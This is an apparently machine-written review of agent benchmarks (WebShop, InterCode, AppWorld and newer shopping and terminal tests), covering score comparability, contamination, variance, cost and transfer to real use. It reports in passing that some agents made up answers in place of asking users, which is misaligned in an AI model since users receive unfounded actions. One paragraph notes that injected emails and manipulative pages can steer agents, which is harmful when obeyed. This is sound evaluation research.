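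| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1% | 83.3% | 47.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 77.4% | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 75.6% | 50.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 71.4% | 30.2% | 41.0% |

The gains from skills range from 4 to 23 points, and the strongest models gained least. With skills, DeepSeek-V3 completed more normal tasks than GPT-5.4 did without them. A ranking that mixed scores with and without skills would therefore put the models in the wrong order.

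GPT-4o's plain scores on both test sets are identical to those of the best GPT-4o agent from 2024, so they were probably copied from the leaderboard. If so, its 22.6-point gain on the normal set may partly come from other differences between the two agents.

All seven models ran without extended reasoning, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. *CauProphet* (2026) uses GPT-6 Sol, but its AppWorld experiment covers only 16 selected tasks. These include training tasks and three challenge tasks that the researchers used for calibration, so success on this selection can't be compared with TGC on a full test set.

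#### What counts as a skill library?

Giving an agent more skills does not always help. In one task, the user wants a coffee grinder from Amazon that fits on a counter 6.3 inches wide and deep. With no skills, the agent ignored the size and failed. It also failed with the full skill library, which included irrelevant rules, such as one about checking Spotify playback. It succeeded when the program left out two of these rules.

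To decide which skills to leave out, Wang, Zhou and colleagues had each model attempt 15 development tasks 12 times, with a random selection of skills each time. For every skill and task, they calculated:

```
effect = success rate with the skill − success rate without it
```

For a new task, the program looks up the eight most similar development tasks and leaves out the skills that seem to have lowered performance on those tasks. Each estimate of a skill's effect is rough, because a given skill was present in only about five of the 12 attempts. Averaging over similar tasks makes the estimates more reliable.

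The library also contains five procedures that the researchers wrote by hand, such as how to read every page of a long list, so the gains come partly from human advice. An earlier type of library, ACE, raised GPT-5.1's normal score by 5.4 points but lowered its challenge score by 2.6. The label "with skills", like "with a harness", therefore covers different settings.

#### Solving three tasks together

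Pu and colleagues describe HCL-GP, a system by Sohrabi and colleagues (2026), as reusing parts of earlier solutions and debugging them at test time. They mark its protocol as non-standard because it handles the tasks of a scenario together.

In the standard protocol, an agent works on one task at a time and cannot carry anything over to the next. Suppose the three variants of a scenario ask for the most-liked song in three different music libraries. A system that sees all three can write one program and try it on each. If the program fails on the largest library because it reads only the first page, the system can find the mistake and correct it for all three. An agent that sees only a small library might never discover the problem.

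Debugging also makes mistakes less harmful if each trial begins with a new copy of the databases. If a program pays the wrong person in one trial, the payment disappears before the next, whereas it would remain in a real payment app.

The joint protocol also changes the meaning of scenario goal completion (SGC), which normally measures whether an agent succeeds in three separate attempts. If one program serves all three variants, they will mostly pass or fail together, and SGC will be close to TGC. A high score would be good evidence that the system can write a reliable program for a recurring job, but not that an agent handles an unfamiliar request correctly the first time. Scores from the joint protocol and the normal one therefore belong in separate rankings.

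The abbreviation SGC can also cause confusion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues expand it as "Sub-Goal Completion", which sounds like partial credit within a task, but AppWorld's SGC is stricter than TGC.

#### Results listed by model

The AIMS Lab at Stanford University publishes a database of AppWorld results listed by model. Its figure for GPT-4.1 is 62.1%, which matches the combined normal and challenge results of CUGA, a system of several cooperating agents that completed 363 of 585 tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' plain agent completed about 55% with the same model.

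The database also lists two versions of GPT-4o, one from May 2024 at 27.0% and one from August 2024 at 47.4%. Most of this difference could come from the harness rather than the model. The higher figure matches Gupta and colleagues' agent, which had worked examples in its prompt. The lower one is probably an average over four simpler agents, the best of which completed 36% of the tasks.

#### How many tasks?

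AppWorld's release contains 732 of its 750 tasks, but the test sets are complete. Papers also differ in which of the released tasks they train on. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains on all 147 available training and development tasks, while Pu and colleagues train on only the 90 training tasks. Neither uses test tasks for training, but the first gives an agent 63% more tasks to practise on.

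### InterCode: one name for several tests

InterCode combines several kinds of task, so an overall "InterCode score" has no clear meaning. Even a score on one part is hard to interpret without the test settings, because GPT-3.5's SQL results ranged from 10.5% to 72.8% depending on the number of turns and whether it had the database schema.

For Bash, the tasks and the grader may differ too, depending on whether researchers used the original set or Westenfelder and colleagues' corrected version.

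The capture-the-flag puzzles show how leaving tasks out affects a percentage. Inspect Evals drops the 22 puzzles that need internet access. Suppose an agent without access solves 70 of the remaining 78:

| Puzzles in the denominator | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 70 | 90% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |

A score of 78% could mean that an isolated agent solved every puzzle in the full set that can be solved in isolation, or that it failed 17 puzzles in the reduced set. Readers cannot judge whether the set is saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong agents, without knowing which is true, so a result should give the number of puzzles solved as well as the percentage.

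### Has the model seen the tasks before?

Training on a benchmark's official training set is legitimate if researchers report it. Contamination is a more serious problem. It occurs when a model's training data contains the test tasks or their answers, which means the model can succeed through memorization.

InterCode is the most exposed of the three benchmarks to training-data contamination because its Bash, SQL and Python answers come from datasets that were public before InterCode existed. A model that has memorized Spider's SQL queries already has the table names that the agent is supposed to look up. GPT-4 answered only 9.1% of the SQL questions in one turn without the schema. If a newer model does far better under the same conditions, its training data may have included the databases, although the model might also just be better at guessing names. Researchers could tell the difference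 by renaming the tables and columns, which would make memorized queries fail without changing how much exploration the questions need.

In WebShop, a memorised answer would be the target product. To generate better actions for a failed agent, Liao and Liang openly use a program that has access to the hidden product data. It searches for the target's title, clicks on it, selects the requested options and buys. A model that remembered the title could do the same without comparing any products. Changing the prices would not prevent this, because the target always stays below the price limit.

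AppWorld releases its tests in encrypted form, so ordinary text from the web is less likely to include them. Encryption only protects against accidental exposure, since anyone who runs the benchmark must be able to decrypt the tests. The AIMS Lab decrypted the leaderboard's result files to build its database, which covers 521 tasks and uses their original instructions. Instructions reveal much less than solutions, because an agent that has seen "request each person's share" still has to find out who owes what. Successful episodes would reveal more, because they contain working code for the test tasks.

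Contamination can occur through the harness alone. In *HarnessX*, evidence from the scored tasks went into the harness, so the test would not have been independent even with a model that had never seen WebShop.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

On the 168 normal tasks, Pu and colleagues' leaderboard score of 86.9% is 3.7 points, or about six tasks, above their agent's average over four runs with 100 turns. Another agent with a single score of 85% would therefore rank lower on the leaderboard but might be better on average. On the challenge set, the difference between Pu and colleagues' leaderboard score and their average was only 1.5 points.

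Scores from small samples can also differ by chance. In a trial of 60 WebShop episodes, Liao and Liang's Llama agent succeeded on 22%. In 100 later episodes with different requests, it succeeded on 14%. Each result has a margin of error of at least seven points, so the difference may not reflect a change in the agent.

The 168 tasks in AppWorld's normal set also provide less information than 168 unrelated tasks would. With unrelated tasks, a score of 86.9% would have a margin of error of about five points. But the failures of Pu and colleagues' agent were concentrated in a few scenarios, and allowing for this raises the margin to seven points or more. The margin reflects uncertainty about how the agent would score on other tasks of the same kind. When two agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them more precisely by counting the scenarios on which they differ.

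Training adds another source of variation. In *T²PO*, the success rate of agents based on Qwen3-8B and trained with GRPO had a standard deviation of eight points across three runs, compared with 0.6 for the paper's own method. Testing one trained agent many times would not reveal this variation, because it comes from repeating the training. Researchers who recommend a training method should therefore repeat the training, while those who recommend a particular agent can repeat just the test.

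Researchers also combine repeated runs in different ways. A "mean@4" score is the average of four runs, while "pass@4" counts a task as solved if any of the four succeeds. Pu and colleagues' agent with 50 turns scored 79.5% on mean@4 and 89.2% on pass@4 on the normal set. Pass@4 is relevant if something can reliably pick out the successful attempt. When an agent has only one attempt, such as when making a payment, mean@4 is the success rate to expect. Pu and colleagues' comparison of AppWorld systems mixes single runs with averages over three, four and eight runs. They warn that it shows how types of method compare and does not rank the individual systems.

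### What did the score cost?

The *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard lists what each run cost in API fees. Four agents from 2024 used the same version of GPT-4o:

| TGC | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| 30.2% | $451 | $3.58 |
| 19.7% | $767 | $9.35 |
| 19.2% | $72 | $0.90 |
| 18.0% | $132 | $1.76 |

The second agent cost more than ten times as much as the third and completed only two more tasks. Each agent ran only once, so this advantage might disappear in another run. The best agent's value is harder to judge. It completed 46 more tasks than the cheapest, at an extra cost of about $8 each. That could be worth paying if a task would take a person an hour, but might not be if it would take a minute.

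Prices have changed since 2024, so these amounts don't show what it costs to run AppWorld today. Token counts stay useful for longer, but they are hard to compare between models that divide text differently. If papers reported both, readers could recalculate the cost at current prices.

API fees for the test also exclude the cost of preparing the agent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran 180 extra episodes per model to measure the effects of skills, and Pu and colleagues trained their agent on 259,200 episodes. *HarnessX* had a budget of 100 to 175 million tokens per benchmark for improving the harness. Preparation costs matter less if someone then uses the agent for thousands of tasks, but they can make up most of the total if the agent is only used to get a benchmark result.

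### What a score should state

A reader can judge whether two scores are comparable if each comes with the following information:

- **Tasks:** the benchmark version, the test set, the number of tasks and any the researchers left out. For WebShop, this includes the number of products and who or what wrote the requests.
- **Preparation:** any training, worked examples, skills or harness changes based on the benchmark's tasks, and which tasks they came from.
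- **Agent:** the exact model, its reasoning setting and the harness.
- **Limits:** the turn budget, the text limit and whether the agent can restart or submit more than once.
- **Metric:** success rate, Task Score, TGC or SGC, and the version of the grader.
- **Runs:** the number of runs, how the researchers combined them, and whether they chose the best one.
- **Cost:** tokens and fees for the test, with preparation listed separately.

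For example, "GPT-5.4 scores 81% on AppWorld" leaves most of these questions unanswered. A better version is "GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning or AppWorld training, completed 81.1% of the 417 challenge tasks as a ReAct agent with at most 40 steps and a temperature of 0." This version would still need the number of runs and the cost.

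## Does success carry over to real websites, unseen apps and live users?

Even a fully described score measures an agent's performance only in the simulated environment. WebShop also tested its agents on two real shopping sites, and AppWorld's challenge set includes apps that don't appear in its training tasks. InterCode seems to have no comparable test, so the evidence on whether its results carry over is indirect.

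### WebShop agents on Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues took 100 of WebShop's test requests and ran their agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training. They converted the sites' pages into the simplified text format that WebShop gives its agents, then scored every episode by hand with WebShop's reward formula. Each cell of the table gives the Task Score followed by the success rate. The human results on WebShop are those of average workers.

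| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation agent | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation agent with reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People | 75.5 / 50.0% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The trained agents succeeded almost as often on Amazon as in WebShop, and somewhat less often on eBay. The rule baseline did twice as well on Amazon as in WebShop, which Yao and colleagues attribute to Amazon's better search engine.

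With only 100 requests, a success rate of 27% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the imitation agent's eight-point lead over the rule baseline on Amazon could be due to chance. Its 14-point lead on eBay and the gaps between the agents and people on both sites are probably not due to chance.

Scoring by hand may also have raised the agents' scores slightly, because people recognise synonyms that the automatic scorer misses. The agents could therefore have performed slightly worse on Amazon than in the simulator, even though their scores were similar.

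Amazon is the easier site for this test because WebShop's requests are based on products from Amazon. eBay may not have sold some of those products, which could be one reason people succeeded on only 40% of the requests there.

The agents' main weakness also carried over. As in WebShop, the agent trained with reinforcement learning scored lower than the imitation agent on options such as size and colour, on Amazon (47.0 against 53.7) and on eBay (39.5 against 52.3). This consistency suggests that WebShop measures habits that matter on real sites.

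The experiment suggests that small models trained in WebShop in 2022 learned something about shopping that did not depend on WebShop's search engine. It can't show that a higher WebShop score predicts a higher score on Amazon, because it compared only three agents, and the two trained ones were almost tied. Current models also start with a lot of general knowledge, so their WebShop scores may reflect different skills.

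### Newer comparisons with live sites

Later work on training in simulators has had mixed results. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (2025) trained a model in WebShop for 2,000 steps. Its accuracy on parts of VisualWebBench, a test of understanding web pages from images, rose by at most two points. *WebFactory* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on synthetic websites and tested it on live ones. Its accuracy was 79.3% on Amazon, 75.6% on Airbnb and 77.4% on Booking, well ahead of general models without this training. Models can evidently learn skills in a simulator that work on live sites, but how much they learn depends on the training, and the WebShop run was very short.

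To see whether a simulator is a good *test*, *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built simulated copies of three live shops and ran GPT-5 on matching tasks in both. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in the live shops and 72.4% in the copies. But in 26.8% of the matched runs, it succeeded in one and failed in the other.

That sounds worse than it is, because an agent's choices vary even between two runs on the same site. If GPT-5 had a 72.5% chance of success on every task, two independent runs would disagree about 40% of the time:

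```
2 × 0.725 × 0.275 ≈ 0.40
```

Chance alone would cause less disagreement than this in practice, since some tasks are easier than others. Repeated runs in the same live shop would show how much of the 26.8% comes from differences between the shop and its copy.

The results for particular kinds of task are more worrying:

| Task | Live shops | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% |
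| Filter products | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Complete a long task with several steps | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Look up shipping information | 11.1% | 22.2% |

The averages match partly because these differences cancel out. Savadikar and colleagues explain that filtering and looking up policies are easier in the copies because the pages have cleaner code and the policies are shorter. WebShop's pages are even simpler, so information may also be easier to find there than on a real site. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 judged whether each of these runs succeeded, including its own.

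According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well online shops work for agents, later studies on live sites found that agents complete far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. But sites cause some of these failures, so live tests partly measure the site as well as the agent. If a shop blocks automated visitors or doesn't state whether a jacket is waterproof, even a perfect agent can't complete the purchase.

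### AppWorld's unfamiliar apps

Without skill libraries, Wang, Zhou and colleagues' ReAct agents all scored lower on the challenge set than on the normal set, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Normal set | Challenge set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 81.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 52.5% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 70.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 50.4% | 16.3 |
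| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1% | 47.0% | 22.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the normal set but almost 11 points worse on the challenge set, so a high score on the normal set doesn't guarantee one on the challenge set.

The challenge set is harder in other ways besides its unfamiliar apps, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of those apps alone. AppWorld divides its tasks into three levels of difficulty, and the hardest level makes up 47% of the challenge set and 37% of the normal set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report scores by level, but these are usable for only two of the models. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the percentages fit three groups of equal size, but the real levels differ in size. GPT-5.1's scores by level on the normal set are inconsistent with its overall score.

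| Level | DeepSeek-V3, normal | DeepSeek-V3, challenge | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 89.5% | 61.1% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 45.3% | 79.2% | 43.3% |
| 3 (hardest) | 46.0% | 43.1% | 41.3% | 45.1% |

These figures make it possible to estimate how much the mix of levels matters. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 kept its normal success rate at each level but faced the challenge set's mix, which is about 17% level 1, 36% level 2 and 47% level 3:

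```
0.17 × 89.5 + 0.36 × 75.0 + 0.47 × 46.0 ≈ 64
```

Its score would fall from 69% to 64%, so the mix of difficulty levels explains about five points of the 22-point gap. For GPT-4.1, the mix explains about four of 16 points. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the easier levels, especially level 2, while the hardest tasks are about equally hard in both sets.

But unfamiliar apps may not explain the rest either. None of these models had trained on AppWorld's tasks, so apart from any worked examples in the prompt, the apps in the normal set were as new to them as the additional apps in the challenge set. Those additional apps may be harder to operate.

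An agent trained on AppWorld gives a better test, because some of the apps really are familiar to it. Pu and colleagues measured the same model before and after training on 90 tasks, with 100 turns per episode:

| Test set | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.4% | 83.2% | 50.8 |
| Challenge | 19.7% | 66.1% | 46.4 |

Comparing gains over the untrained model largely controls for the difference in difficulty between the normal and challenge sets. Training helped almost as much on the challenge set as on the normal one, so most of what the agent learned must have been general, such as how to read documentation and correct errors in its code. This is the strongest evidence of transfer for any of the three benchmarks.

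Success on AppWorld's unseen apps is still transfer within one simulated world. The new apps have the same documentation style and simulated people as the old ones, and AppWorld seems to have no equivalent of WebShop's test on real sites. Pu and colleagues also raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, but this was a different model, trained on software repair. Their method carried over to a new field, but they did not test whether the AppWorld agent itself would.

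### InterCode and longer terminal work

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, describes InterCode as a forerunner of today's terminal benchmarks, which have much longer tasks. InterCode usually allowed an agent ten commands per task. An expert needs an average of about 207 minutes for a task in Terminal-Bench 2 and more than 1,000 minutes for one in *LongCLI-Bench* (2026).

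No study seems to have tested whether InterCode scores predict success on these longer tasks. An easy test would be to run the same ten or twenty models on InterCode and Terminal-Bench and compare the rankings. For now, the nearest evidence is how well scores on newer benchmarks predict each other.

They don't always agree. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists these scores for two models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (repository repair) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) |
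|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.8% | 88.3% |

The list gives the highest reported score for each model, so different harnesses may have caused part of the reversal. *Terminal Agents* mentions one terminal benchmark on which the choice of harness changed scores by 18 points. But *Before They Can Solve* (2026) found similar disagreements among ten models. Kimi K2, for example, ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench.

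The same paper also reports more encouraging results from short exercises built from records of repository work. Models' scores on these exercises before their final training had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with the finished models' scores on Terminal-Bench, where 1 means an identical ranking. A short test can therefore predict the rough order of models on longer work, at least when its material resembles that work. InterCode might do this too, but it is unlikely to separate two models of similar strength.

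#### What length adds

In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), coding agents' average score fell as tasks got longer. The longer tasks also differed in content, so length may not have been the cause.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. Researchers divide a long task into stages and save the environment at the start of each one. They run the agent on each stage separately, and then on the whole task with a matching budget. If an agent completes each of 20 stages 95% of the time and the stages are independent, it should complete the whole task about 36% of the time:

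```
0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
```

If the agent succeeds only 15% of the time, the length of the task is itself causing trouble, perhaps because the agent forgets information or small errors build up. If it succeeds more than 36% of the time, it may be correcting early mistakes later on. InterCode's tasks are similar to single stages, so a high score on them doesn't show how well an agent would handle a longer task.

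Without such a design, it is easy to mistake a symptom for a cause. *Benchmarking the Residual* cites a software benchmark in which agents sometimes shortened the record of their earlier work to make room for more. All 71 attempts in which they did this failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. Losing information might have caused the failures, but attempts that were already going badly might also have run long enough to fill the available space.

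### Unclear requests and approval

WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld all give the agent its full instruction at the start, and no one answers questions. AppWorld-UL, the extension by Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, adds a user whom the agent can message. Its 516 tasks are altered versions of tasks from the challenge set, and they introduce three kinds of problem:

- **Unclear requests:** The user asks the agent to return a shirt but has bought several.
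- **Impossible requests:** The user wants to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist.
- **Approval:** The user wants the agent to check with them if, for example, a price has gone up.

A language model plays the user. It has a list of questions the agent may need to ask, with an answer to each, and deflects other questions with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself." An answer can also change the task. For example, a user who learns that the larger shirt is out of stock might decide to keep the old one. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues checked 312 of the simulated user's replies and found only four wrong.

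To succeed, the agent has to pass the tests on the final state and ask every necessary question. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. It managed only 35.7% of those that combine two or three problems. To find out why the tasks are so hard, the researchers varied what GPT-5.5 knew:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original AppWorld tasks | 85.3% |
| Altered tasks, with the user's answers in the prompt | 78.1% |
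| Altered tasks, with a user who answers questions | 41.8% |
| Altered tasks, with a user who refuses to answer | 12.8% |

GPT-5.5 could do most of the tasks when it had all the details it needed. Having to ask the user for missing details lowered its score by 36 points, while the other changes to the tasks lowered it by only seven. An AppWorld score of 85% is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will cope with a user who leaves something out.

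In failed episodes, agents asked only about 40% of the necessary questions. Some didn't notice the problem, and others noticed it but made up an answer. But some agents asked more questions than others and still scored lower. Some asked a good question, got a useful answer and then forgot part of the original request.

The best agents succeeded on 67.7% of the approval tasks and 50.0% of the unclear ones. The approval tasks may have been easier because the user states in advance when the agent should check with them. These tasks test whether an agent follows a rule about permission, which is easier than judging for itself when a purchase is risky enough to ask. The agent still has the passwords to all of the user's accounts, so the tasks don't limit what it can access.

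### Customers who change their minds

Many shoppers don't know exactly what they want until they see what is available, and several shopping environments from 2026 include customers like this.

In *ShopSimulator* (2026), the agent may have to work out the request over several turns of conversation. Even GPT-5 succeeded less than 35% of the time. Having to clarify the request reduced success most for smaller models. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 50%, compared with 14% for the larger Qwen3-235B.

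*RealWorldShop* (2026) includes customers who add requirements, reverse a preference or reject a suggestion, and scores fell in all of these cases. It rates each reply and the whole session. GPT-5 averaged 1.45 for single replies but 1.20 for sessions, and every other system showed a similar drop. For example, an agent might suggest a good tent and then suggest a sleeping bag that exceeds the customer's new budget.

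Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, solve a grading problem that such customers create. If a customer first mentions batteries in their ninth message, the agent shouldn't be marked down for not searching for them after the second. Their program therefore sets when the customer will reveal each item before the conversation starts, and grades each search only against the items revealed by then.

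Eight open-weight agents, tested in 160 trials each, failed in quite different ways. Some bought things the customer didn't want, some searched badly, and some described products inaccurately. Two agents made errors about prices and stock equally often, but one made four times as many unsupported claims about product features as the other. A grader that scores only the final purchase, as WebShop's does, would miss this difference.

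Other benchmarks extend the shopping task. *AgenticShop* (2026) lists several, including ShoppingBench, where the agent has to make the best use of discounts and free shipping, and Amazon-Bench, which adds tasks such as managing an account or a wish list. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the agent has to work out the customer's requirements from the request, a profile and follow-up questions.

### Hostile content, screens and changing software

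None of the three benchmarks deliberately includes content designed to mislead the agent. A real inbox might contain an email that tells the agent to send money to a stranger, and a real shop might preselect an expensive warranty. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research showing that manipulative page designs steer agents more readily than they steer people. An agent could therefore match human shoppers on WebShop and still be easier to cheat than they are on a real site.

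Seeing the screen may matter less to agents than one might expect. WebShop's models read simplified text, and AppWorld's agents call APIs without seeing the apps. Savadikar and colleagues tested several models with two harnesses, one that described each page as structured text and another that added screenshots. The results were similar, so the text seems to have contained most of what the agents needed for these shopping tasks. Text wouldn't be enough for a request such as "a lamp like the one in this photo", and many programs have no good text version of their screens.

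Unlike a benchmark, live software also changes. Shops rearrange their pages and may show different versions to different visitors. An agent trained for thousands of episodes in one WebShop catalogue never has to adjust to such changes. ShopGym offers a compromise by generating many shops that differ from each other but never change. In ten generated shops, the number of filter checkboxes on a product-list page ranged from 0 to 93. Researchers could train an agent in some shops and test it in others.

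### Agents with real people

Simulated users answer politely and have fixed goals. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) studied real people's ratings of coding agents. It checked whether a newer model's ratings rose most on the types of task where its benchmark scores also rose most. The correlation between the two gains was 0.66 when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but −0.11 when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.

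Real coding sessions also look different from benchmark tasks. A third of the sessions sampled in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, users switched between asking questions, planning, reviewing and changing code.

However, more messages don't necessarily make a task harder. When the same researchers split 700 repair tasks into several steps, the agents' costs roughly doubled, but the number of tasks they solved showed no stable change. AppWorld-UL gave a very different result, probably because its agents had to realise that something was missing, whereas in the split tasks the user supplied the next step. The difficulty seems to lie in knowing when to ask, and a benchmark could include long conversations without testing this.

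### The case for leaving these features out

A simpler environment makes it easier to tell why an agent failed. If an AppWorld agent pays the wrong person, the agent is usually at fault, because the instruction was complete and the app worked. With a live user and a real app, the user might have given the wrong name or the app might have changed. *WebMall* (2025), which tests agents on comparing prices across shops, likewise uses four fixed, simulated shops so that every agent faces the same conditions.

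Simulations are also safer, because an agent makes thousands of mistakes in training and on a real site each one could result in an unwanted order. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, note that real websites are unsafe for an agent to explore and hard to reset, and that they rarely provide feedback that a program can check.

More realistic tests also take more time or money. On Amazon, people took an average of 815 seconds to complete one of Yao and colleagues' requests, and someone then had to score the result, which WebShop does automatically. Realistic simulations have become cheaper, at about $60 for each shop in ShopGym. But to add a user to AppWorld, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues spent about six hours designing and checking each alteration to a task.

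Each added feature can also make the grading less certain. GPT-5.5's score in AppWorld-UL ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which model played the user, with the agent and tasks unchanged. Switching the user model could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents a few points apart. ShopGym needs a language model to judge success, whereas AppWorld's tests always give the same result for the same final state.

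The simple benchmarks are also useful as controls for the realistic ones. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues could show that asking questions was the main difficulty only because they knew that GPT-5.5 had scored 85.3% on the original tasks. Without that score, its 41.8% on the more realistic tasks might just have meant that it was bad at operating apps. Researchers testing whether an agent is ready for real users therefore have good reason to run both kinds of test and to add one complication at a time.
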